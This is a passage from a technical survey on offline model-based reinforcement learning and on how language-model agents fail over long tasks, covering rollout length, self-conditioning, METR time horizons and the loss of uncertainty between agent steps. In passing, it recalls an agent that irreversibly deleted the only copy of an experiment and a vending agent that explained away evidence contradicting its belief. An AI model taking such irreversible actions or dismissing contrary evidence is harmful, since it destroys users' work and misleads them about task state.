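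The first two columns of the table show the same algorithm, SAC+BC, with shorter and longer updates. It learns values by bootstrapping while staying close to the recorded actions. The longer updates cover 25 steps in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks. Hierarchical cloning learns no values and imitates the recordings at two levels, choosing a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and then actions to reach it. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, generates 32 such subgoals and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The maze results use 100 million recorded steps, and the others use a billion.

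| Task | One-step updates | 25- or 50-step updates | Hierarchical cloning | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Giant maze | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% |

Longer updates greatly improved results on the puzzles and the maze without any change to the network. Making the one-step networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the tasks. These results support the explanation that errors build up through bootstrapping.

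The cube results need a different explanation, because longer updates made no difference there and hierarchical cloning, which uses no value estimates, did best. Park and colleagues argue that a long horizon also makes the policy itself more complex, because the right action now can depend in a complicated way on a distant goal. Subgoals break this into simpler problems. SHARSA may also benefit from limited choice, because selecting from 32 subgoals that resemble the recordings is less likely to favour an overestimated option than searching over everything the robot could do.

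Longer updates use the rewards that followed the recorded actions, so if those actions were poor, the target will be lower than what a better policy could achieve. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the recordings are nearly optimal over short stretches. A world model can avoid this restriction by predicting the rewards of the new policy's actions, but then the target contains the model's errors.

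### Penalising uncertainty or averaging over it

Pessimistic methods protect against model exploitation by lowering the predicted rewards of plans that the recordings cover poorly. Many of them identify these plans with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same recordings, whose predictions usually differ more where there is less data. If U(s, a) is the standard deviation of the models' predictions for action a in state s, the planner can replace each predicted reward r with r − λU(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

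*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. MOPO applies a mild penalty and typically limits rollouts to one to five steps. MOReL ends a rollout with a large penalty when the models' predictions differ too much. RAMBO trains the model to predict lower returns for the policy, which approximates planning against the worst model consistent with the recordings.

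Like Smith and Winkler's adjustment, a penalty makes uncertain forecasts less attractive. But the adjustment moves forecasts towards an average, which raises unusually low ones, while a penalty only subtracts. An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its models share, because their predictions still agree.

Ni and colleagues instead maximise the average return over the plausible models, and let the policy adapt as the agent learns which one fits the real environment. They illustrate this with a bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown chances of paying out. Arm 0 has a 50% chance of paying 1. The recordings contain only pulls of arm 0, so they don't show how often arm 1 pays. The agent then gets 100 pulls.

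In their ensemble, the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about arm 1 as about arm 0. With a strong enough penalty, the agent chooses arm 0 every time and earns about 50. The agent without a penalty trains on models in which arm 1 is sometimes better and sometimes worse, so it learns to try arm 1 and then settle on one of the two. Ni and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when arm 1 was the poorer choice and clearly better when arm 1 gave rewards more often.

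For example, suppose the agent pulls arm 1 ten times, then switches back to arm 0 unless arm 1 paid at least six times. It earns about 47 in total if arm 1 pays 30% of the time and about 67 if arm 1 pays 70% of the time. When both cases are equally likely, it averages 57. Averaging over the models without adapting would bring no benefit here, because the two arms would have the same expected payoff. The gain comes from the option to switch back, and it depends on the trial being low-risk. If a single pull of arm 1 could destroy the machine, the pessimistic agent might be right never to pull it.

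### When longer rollouts are safer

Without a penalty, the agent needs another way to control overestimated values, and Ni and colleagues propose longer rollouts. If a rollout lasts H steps, the target for the value estimate is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ,

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards predicted by the model and Q is the agent's own estimate for the point where the rollout stops. The weight on Q shrinks as H grows. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.95 after five steps, 0.37 after a hundred and 0.08 after 250. Short rollouts can also end in states from which no rollout ever continues. Training uses the estimates for these states as targets but never corrects them directly.

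Ni and colleagues prove that an error in the final estimate has its effect multiplied by γᴴ. Their proof leaves out the model's own errors, but these are easy to add. Let b be the error in the next predicted reward, and let E be the error in the value estimate, assumed to be the same wherever the rollout stops. Another step adds up to γᴴb of model error and removes γᴴ(1 − γ)E of value error. The longer rollout therefore has the lower error bound if

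b < (1 − γ)E.

With γ = 0.99, a rollout should continue as long as the error in the next reward is less than 1% of the error in the value estimate. Suppose the model's reward error starts at zero and grows by 0.002 with each step. The table gives the largest possible error in the target for two sizes of value error.

| Rollout length | Value error of 50 | Value error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 5.0 |
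| 25 | 39.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 23.5 | 7.1 |
| 250 | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 19.0 |

The model is the same in both columns, but the best rollout length is about 250 steps when the value estimate is poor and about 25 when it is good. A short rollout avoids model error by relying more on the value estimate, so it is safer only if that estimate is accurate enough. The bound of Janner and colleagues in the previous section balances model error against the loss from starting at states that an older policy visited, but does not include the accuracy of the value estimate.

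In practice, b varies from place to place, so Ni and colleagues do not fix the rollout length in advance. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and draws one at random for each rollout. It stops the rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings, but it does not lower any rewards. Layer normalisation limits how far the model can move the state in one step, so a predicted state can drift from its starting point only linearly. In one test on a simulated runner, predictions without this limit began to diverge after around ten steps.

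NEUBAY's rollouts were much longer than those of most earlier methods. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Stricter stopping rules shortened the rollouts and made the results much worse. On twelve walking and running datasets, the average score fell from 80.1 to 45.1 when rollouts stopped at the 99th percentile of disagreement in the recordings instead of the maximum, and to 22.5 at the 90th percentile. In the failed runs, the value estimates were far higher than the returns the policies achieved, as expected from the trade-off.

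Across all 33 datasets, however, averaging over models did not beat pessimism overall. The table shows average scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
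| AntMaze, navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of the 7 with mediocre behaviour but moderate variety, but on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and little variety. This partly fits the bandit example, in which adapting helps most when the recordings leave out the best actions.

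Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by testing the policies in the real environment, and reported the best result. This is common practice, and the results they compared against were obtained the same way, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores is also subject to the optimiser's curse. A developer who had only recordings could not tune the settings this way.

The effect of adaptation varied, although the bandit also suggests that it should matter a great deal. Replacing the policy that uses the history of the whole run with one that uses only the current state lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL ones. On the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. For walking and running, long rollouts seem to have contributed much more than adaptation.

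Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average D4RL score, while the strongest penalty reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely by task. On one dataset for a one-legged robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but on AntMaze any penalty made the results much worse. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

Long rollouts can also work when combined with pessimism. MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps, and Ni and colleagues point to a newer method, ADM-v2, that simulates entire 1,000-step episodes with an uncertainty penalty. In tests of ADM-v2, long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak. This fits the rule above because a penalty can reduce both kinds of error. It lowers overestimated values, which favours shorter rollouts, but it also keeps the policy in regions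 where the model is accurate, which makes longer rollouts safe.

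## Failure rates of language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent writes its reasoning and actions as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that this makes long outputs almost certain to go wrong. If every token has the same small chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that the answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with its length. People now apply the same argument to the steps of an agent's task.

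### The argument and its premises

The argument needs three premises:

- **Fixed rate:** every step succeeds with the same probability p.
- **Independence:** an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another.
- **No repair:** a single error ruins the run.

The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. To find the horizon H at which success drops to one half, set p^H = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

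H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, the horizon H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so making errors ten times rarer makes the horizon about ten times longer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. Models can therefore seem to level off on short tests while the length of task they can complete keeps doubling. The horizon is much shorter for work that needs high reliability. At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent can complete 693 steps half the time, but only about 10 steps 99% of the time.

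The chance of an error-free run is the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that all earlier steps were right. If each of those chances is p, the chance of an error-free run over n steps is pⁿ. This holds even when one error makes the next more likely, because by then the run is no longer error-free. Dependence between steps does matter when some runs are harder than others, since a run that has gone well for a long time is probably an easy one. It also matters when the agent can repair errors, because an early mistake may make later repair harder.

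A fixed error rate per step, p, is a stronger assumption. Even during training, p may not stay the same as tasks get longer. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions for cloning, keeping the number of recordings fixed while making them longer forces p down. Whether p stays the same within a run has to be tested experimentally.

### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the facts and the plan, so any failure was in carrying out the plan. In the main test, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

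The test covered seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model had made an error in more than half of its runs. Its average accuracy per turn was therefore about 95.5% or lower, so it must have dropped after the first turn.

The drop could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each answer by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so starting from a wrong total didn't count as a new error.

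With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, kept nearly perfect accuracy. But accuracy fell in the large models too when the history contained errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. This tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own past errors is called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict likely text, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

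The assumption of a fixed error rate therefore fails for two reasons. First, the chance of making a first error at each turn rises as the run gets longer, so the horizon is shorter than the formula predicts from first-turn accuracy. Second, once an error has occurred, self-conditioning can turn one mistake into many and leave the agent less able to recover, though it cannot reduce the share of error-free runs.

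Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for solving the task rather than for continuing the text. Another is that the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they started afresh on each turn. Starting afresh may be easier with a running sum than with most tasks, because the earlier words stay in the context and a model could recalculate the total from them.

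Models without reasoning also stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed them only the most recent turns. This works for a running sum because each total depends only on the previous total and the new number, but an agent editing a large program may need something it read a hundred turns earlier.

In a separate test, the models received all the words at once. The table gives the longest sum each reasoning model could complete with at least 80% accuracy, and the error rate per step that this would imply if the rate were constant.

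| Model (2025) | Steps | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

Newer models have replaced all four, but the comparison shows how the formula works in practice. The longest sum was 18 times as long as the shortest, although the implied accuracies, 99.99% and 99.81%, would be hard to tell apart on a test of single steps. Without written reasoning, even the largest models in the study could not complete more than six steps.

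### Later tests of self-conditioning

Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These judgements are subjective, and a model can also repeat a mistake because the task was too hard for it from the start.

Later controlled experiments support parts of the account. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. After a call failed, all six became more likely to write exactly the same call again, even though the transcript included the error message. When the models always chose their most likely output, they wrote the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before it was in the transcript. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript,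 whatever message followed it, which fits the idea that models continue the pattern they see.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the Qwen3 models again, inserting blocks of text into a long series of trivial steps. The blocks disrupted a counter that the model wrote down and read back at each step far more than they disrupted the processing within a step. The experiment measured the effect of added context and did not repeat the test with planted errors, but it suggests that a single error rate per step can hide large differences between the parts of a step.

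Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that correcting an agent's transcript doesn't always remove the error. In the running sum, an error exists only in the transcript, so correcting the transcript removes it. But an agent with tools may also have written a wrong value to a database, where it stays even after the transcript is corrected.

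One study took 319 runs in which an agent had filled a slot in a plan with a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue each run from the same point with different versions of its history. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct. It was 50% with the original history. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value lowered the score to 44%. Leaving the error visible and adding a note with the correct value gave 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content.

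Rewriting the history did not help, which suggests that copying past errors was not the only problem. The agent can also use a visible error to see what still needs fixing, and the rewrite removed that information. The comparison between the note and the rewrite is limited because they differed in several ways, including who seemed to be speaking. The wrong values also came from other models, so the models that continued the runs were not dealing with their own mistakes.

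In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues paused an agent after a database write, showed it a message reporting success or failure, and independently kept or undid the write. When the write had been undone, a false report of success lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28%. When the write had been kept, a true report of success raised it from 38% to 49%. A history with no visible errors therefore helped the agent only when it was accurate.

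### Constant and falling hazard rates

Steps are hard to count in real work, where one agent may write a program in a single attempt and another in fifty edits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the agent try each task several times, and fits a curve relating success to human time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

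Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that LeCun's arithmetic fits these data if minutes of human work take the place of steps. His model has a constant hazard rate, the hazard rate being the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

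The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

Early results were close to what a constant failure rate predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes at a constant rate, and METR estimated 15. GPT-5 fitted less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, where a constant rate predicts 44.

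Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data using the Weibull distribution, a standard model in the study of lifetimes. It adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. With k below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant. The table shows what the three shapes imply for a 50% horizon of one hour.

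| Task length | Constant hazard, k = 1 | AI agents, k = 0.6 | People, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

With a falling hazard rate, the agent succeeds more often on long tasks and fails more often on short ones than a constant rate predicts. It succeeds about three times as often at four hours and fails more than twice as often at six minutes.

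The difference is largest at high reliability, which much practical work requires. For the same agent, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds with a constant hazard and about 3 seconds with a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about twenty times longer, but the data aren't sufficient to determine which is right. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

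Hamilton found that k changed little as models improved, so the longer horizons came from a lower hazard throughout. Halving a constant hazard doubles every horizon, but if k = 0.6, halving the hazard at every point makes every horizon about 3.2 times longer. Cutting the hazard by about a third is then enough to double the horizon, so METR's trend may require smaller gains in reliability than the constant-hazard model suggests.

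### Why a falling hazard does not prove recovery

These results may mean that agents notice and fix their mistakes, and that people do so even better. Ord raised this possibility for people in 2025. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be only 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.

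However, the curves are based only on whether each attempt passed, not on when it went wrong. They compare short tasks with different, longer ones, so they do not show how the hazard changes during a run. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the combined curve can have a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within every task.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and that an agent that never repairs an error has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and 4 hours on the easy ones. Its average success rate is 55% on one-hour tasks. If the hazard stayed at its first-hour average, the success rate on four-hour tasks would be 9%. It is actually 25%, because the agent fails almost all the hard tasks but still completes half of the easy ones. Combining people of different ability in one curve has the same effect, which may partly explain the low k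 for people.

METR's results show that difficulty varies a great deal, even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs six attempts per task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

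*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, shows that a falling hazard does not even require several kinds of task. Longer tasks are more likely to contain one very hard part, so suppose that the hardest part alone decides the result. If difficulty and ability are both the highest of a set of random draws, and the number of draws for the task is proportional to its length, the chance of success is

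T/(T + t).

With a one-hour horizon, this model gives success rates of 91% at six minutes and 20% at four hours. The four-hour figure matches the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, even though the agent in this model cannot repair errors. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, with the constant hazard and the single hardest part as the two extremes.

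Difficulty may also rise unevenly with the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 of METR's tasks were for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the success curve were read as the course of a single task, a flat stretch like this would look like a low hazard, but it may only reflect which tasks METR chose.

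Evidence that agents recover from errors has to come from within individual runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes. The frozen runs of Pakhomov and colleagues test recovery more directly, because each contains a known error before the agent takes over.

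### How repair changes the formula

Even a modest ability to repair errors changes the arithmetic completely. Suppose that an agent on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that an agent on the wrong track gets back with probability r. After many steps, the chance of being on the right track settles at

r/(e + r).

With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91%, whereas the formula without repair gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps. The calculation with repair assumes that every error can be reversed, but the agent in the first section could not undo deleting the only copy of an experiment.

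Better models may not improve both e and r. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the model to self-correct. If e and r both fell by a factor of ten, the long-run success rate would still be 91%. Outside checks that raise r could then matter more than further gains in accuracy.

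### Which tokens matter

Many errors never need repair, because they do no harm. Choosing a slightly odd synonym rarely affects the rest of an answer, whereas picking the wrong file to edit can decide the whole task. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this into LeCun's formula by dividing the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest:

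P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

They argue that e_non, the error rate on ordinary tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates, so reliability depends mostly on k, the number of key tokens (not the Weibull shape parameter). The table shows the result when key tokens have a 1% error rate and the others have none.

| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
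| Every token | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| One in ten | 37% | 0.004% |
| Square root of the total | 73% | 37% |
| Never more than 50 | 61% | 61% |

If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, success still declines exponentially, but over ten times as many tokens. The more hopeful results in the bottom two rows require k to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, but a percentage like this doesn't show that the share shrinks in longer texts. They present slower growth as a hypothesis and have not fitted their formula to data. Ordinary tokens also need to be very reliable, since an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would cut success by almost two thirds over 10,000 tokens.

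The model is still a useful correction because it shows that an average error rate alone can't determine how long an agent will last. An agent that makes one important decision an hour and one that makes a hundred could have the same accuracy per token but last for very different lengths of time. But longer agent tasks usually involve more decisions, so a fixed limit on k seems less plausible for them than it might for a long essay on one subject.

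In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the debate about pⁿ also overlooks a failure that happens in training. LeCun's argument concerns inference, when the model runs on its own output. It assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well from a correct beginning, and that its predictions get worse once the beginning contains an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that the usual training method can fail to teach the model to predict well even from a correct beginning.

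One example is a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading out from a central point. The model is given a shuffled list of the links and the name of one endpoint, and has to write out the path from the centre to that endpoint. During training, it is always given the correct earlier points when it predicts the next one. After the first step there is only one way to continue, so the model can learn to look up the next link without using the endpoint. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and this shortcut leaves little training signal for learning that step.

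When the trained model writes a path by itself, it picks the first step more or less at random and then follows that path correctly, usually to the wrong end. With five paths, it succeeds about a fifth of the time, however long the paths are. Longer paths do raise its average accuracy per token, because only the first step is a guess. If the paths have ten steps, for example, its average accuracy when given the correct preceding steps is about 92%. The formula for a fixed error rate per step would then predict 43% success for the whole path, about twice the real figure, and would wrongly predict that success falls as paths get longer.

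This failure also needs a different remedy, a training method that makes the model learn the first choice. One such method trains the model to predict several later tokens at once, so that it cannot rely on seeing the correct path. Checking the path for accumulated errors would find none, because every step after the first follows a real link.

### Time horizons in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. On METR's largely software-based tasks, horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

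The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

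Progress is also more uneven on tasks without checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap probably reflects the kind of task, since internal research projects are messier than METR's tasks and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

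A 27-hour horizon is also a poor guide to how much work an agent can do with high reliability. If the hazard is constant, the agent would have an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. If the shape of 0.6 that Hamilton found for earlier models still holds, those horizons would be about 4 hours and less than 90 seconds.

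## Earlier guesses treated as facts

An agent can fail over a long run even when only one of its steps is wrong. Suppose an agent is investigating why an online shop has stopped taking payments, and makes four judgements in turn:

1. The trouble began with last night's software update.
2. The faulty part is the payment service.
3. The cause is a changed setting.
4. Restoring the old setting will fix it.

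Each of the four judgements is 90% likely to be true if the earlier ones are, so the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. But if each step passes on only its conclusion, the agent starts the last step from "a changed setting broke the payment service" with no record that this is only 73% likely. It will then rate the whole chain as 90% likely if it accounts for the last step's uncertainty, or as certain if it doesn't.

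Every later step can be correct given the false premise, unlike in self-conditioning, so checking the steps one at a time may reveal no error. When the chain fails, the first false judgement is the last one in the chain only about 21% of the time, so an agent that rechecks only its latest step will usually miss the original mistake.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that uncertainty estimates should cover the whole run as well as the final answer. It mentions that the probabilities of single steps can be combined by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. The lowest would be 90% in this example, however many steps there were.

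### How the doubt disappears

A program that calls a tool or fills in a form needs one definite value. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model split 51–49 between two options can produce exactly the same output as a model that is 99% sure. The next step has no way to distinguish the two cases, and a well-formed output may look more reliable than it is.

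Some agents deliberately include guesses in their plans. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares two ways of planning when some facts are missing. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations support, then extends the plan as it learns more. The other kind of agent adds hypothesised facts to the observed ones and plans all the way to the goal. Unless the agent marks which facts are hypothetical, later steps will rely on the guesses as if they were observed facts.

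Losing the doubt also makes a mistake harder to correct. The vending agent in the first section assumed that its goods had arrived, and then its sub-agent reported that they were missing. Suppose the agent had put the chance of delivery at 80%, and that goods which have arrived still go missing 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the report should have lowered the chance of delivery to

(0.8 × 0.05)/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) = 17%.

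If the agent starts out 100% certain, the same calculation leaves it 100% certain, whatever the report. An agent that is certain of a premise has to explain contrary evidence without giving up the premise, and the vending agent explained it as a system failure.

### What the next step needs to know

In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a handoff matters. They split question-answering into two roles, a source and a receiver, both played by the same model. In one test, the source read the first third of a passage and passed on its conclusions. The receiver then saw the other two thirds, one after the other, but never the source's part. The other tests were similar but used retrieved facts, mathematical working and articles.

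Their own method, LProp, passes on a probability for each possible answer and numbers from the model's internal state that summarise how the source's evidence bears on that answer. A small trained network then updates both as new evidence arrives. The table sums their results for the model Qwen3-8B on 2,306 questions, 1,548 of which the source had answered correctly.

| What the receiver gets | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Correct at the end |
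|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and internal state (LProp) | 289 | 86 | 1,751 |
| A text summary of the source's evidence, up to 128 tokens | 255 | 87 | 1,716 |
| Probabilities only | 186 | 109 | 1,625 |

LProp beat the other two in all four tests, but the short summary achieved about 83% of LProp's overall gain, and the probabilities alone only 38%. When a probability shows that an answer is doubtful, the evidence behind it helps the receiver work out which answer to prefer instead. The receiver's design also mattered. Another network that received only the source's probabilities ended with 1,676 correct answers.

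On one statistics question, the source gave answer D a probability of 92% and answer B 5%. After a second solution and a check of that solution, LProp gave B 87%. The researchers picked this example afterwards because it showed a recovery, but it illustrates why the source has to pass on its less likely answers too. On the open-ended questions, LProp could only switch to an answer the source had already considered.

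Shi and colleagues scored the final answers against known ones, so no language model had to judge what went wrong. However, none of the versions they compared passed along only the answer, so the results don't show how much damage that would do. The tasks were also short, and the models were small.

*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) found that carrying uncertainty from one agent to the next helped identify faulty intermediate steps on 300 medical questions. Those steps had no answer key, and GPT-5.5 labeled them right or wrong.

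### False assumptions in failed runs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang and colleagues studied why agents fail at ordinary tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, builds long tasks by extending or combining short ones. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Of the 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed.

Two of the seven failure categories involve unverified premises. The first, false assumption, is a premise the agent never checked. For example, a web agent read "126 records found" on a report about products as the total number of customer reviews. The second, history error accumulation, includes cases where an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from a table and then bases all its later analysis on that table.

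Both categories were rare. False assumptions accounted for 7.5% of failures on databases, or about four runs. On websites, they accounted for 1.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 5.4% of Claude's. History error accumulation appeared only in the operating-system tasks, where it accounted for 0.1% of failures, or about one run. Planning errors were the largest category in all four settings, ranging from 37% of failures on operating systems to 95% with the robot arms.

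A language model assigned these labels. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with a human expert's on 40 failed runs and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two human experts who labelled 40 runs agreed less, with a kappa of 0.61, so the boundaries between the categories are partly a matter of judgement.

The labels probably understate how often a false premise contributes. Wang and colleagues say that one run can involve several kinds of failure, but their percentages count only one main cause per run. In one example, a robot arm moved to a preset position without checking that the red cube was there, which could be labeled a bad plan or a false assumption. Rahman and colleagues, whose study is described in the first section, classified individual mistakes instead of whole runs, and their models attributed about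 61% of the late mistakes to earlier ones. The gap between 61% and 0.1% is too large to come from differences between the agents alone, and much of it probably comes from what each study counted.

### Belief trapping and explicit belief states

If an agent's written conclusions don't show how uncertain they are, the agent could record that uncertainty separately. In the theory of planning with incomplete information, a belief state assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, given everything the agent has done and seen. It contains all the information from the past that the agent needs to choose its next action well.

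The agent updates the belief state in two steps. It first predicts how the world will have changed after its action a, then corrects the prediction using its new observation o:

predicted b(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

new b(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × predicted b(s′)

Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, T is the chance of moving from s to s′, and Z is the chance of observing o in s′. The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1.

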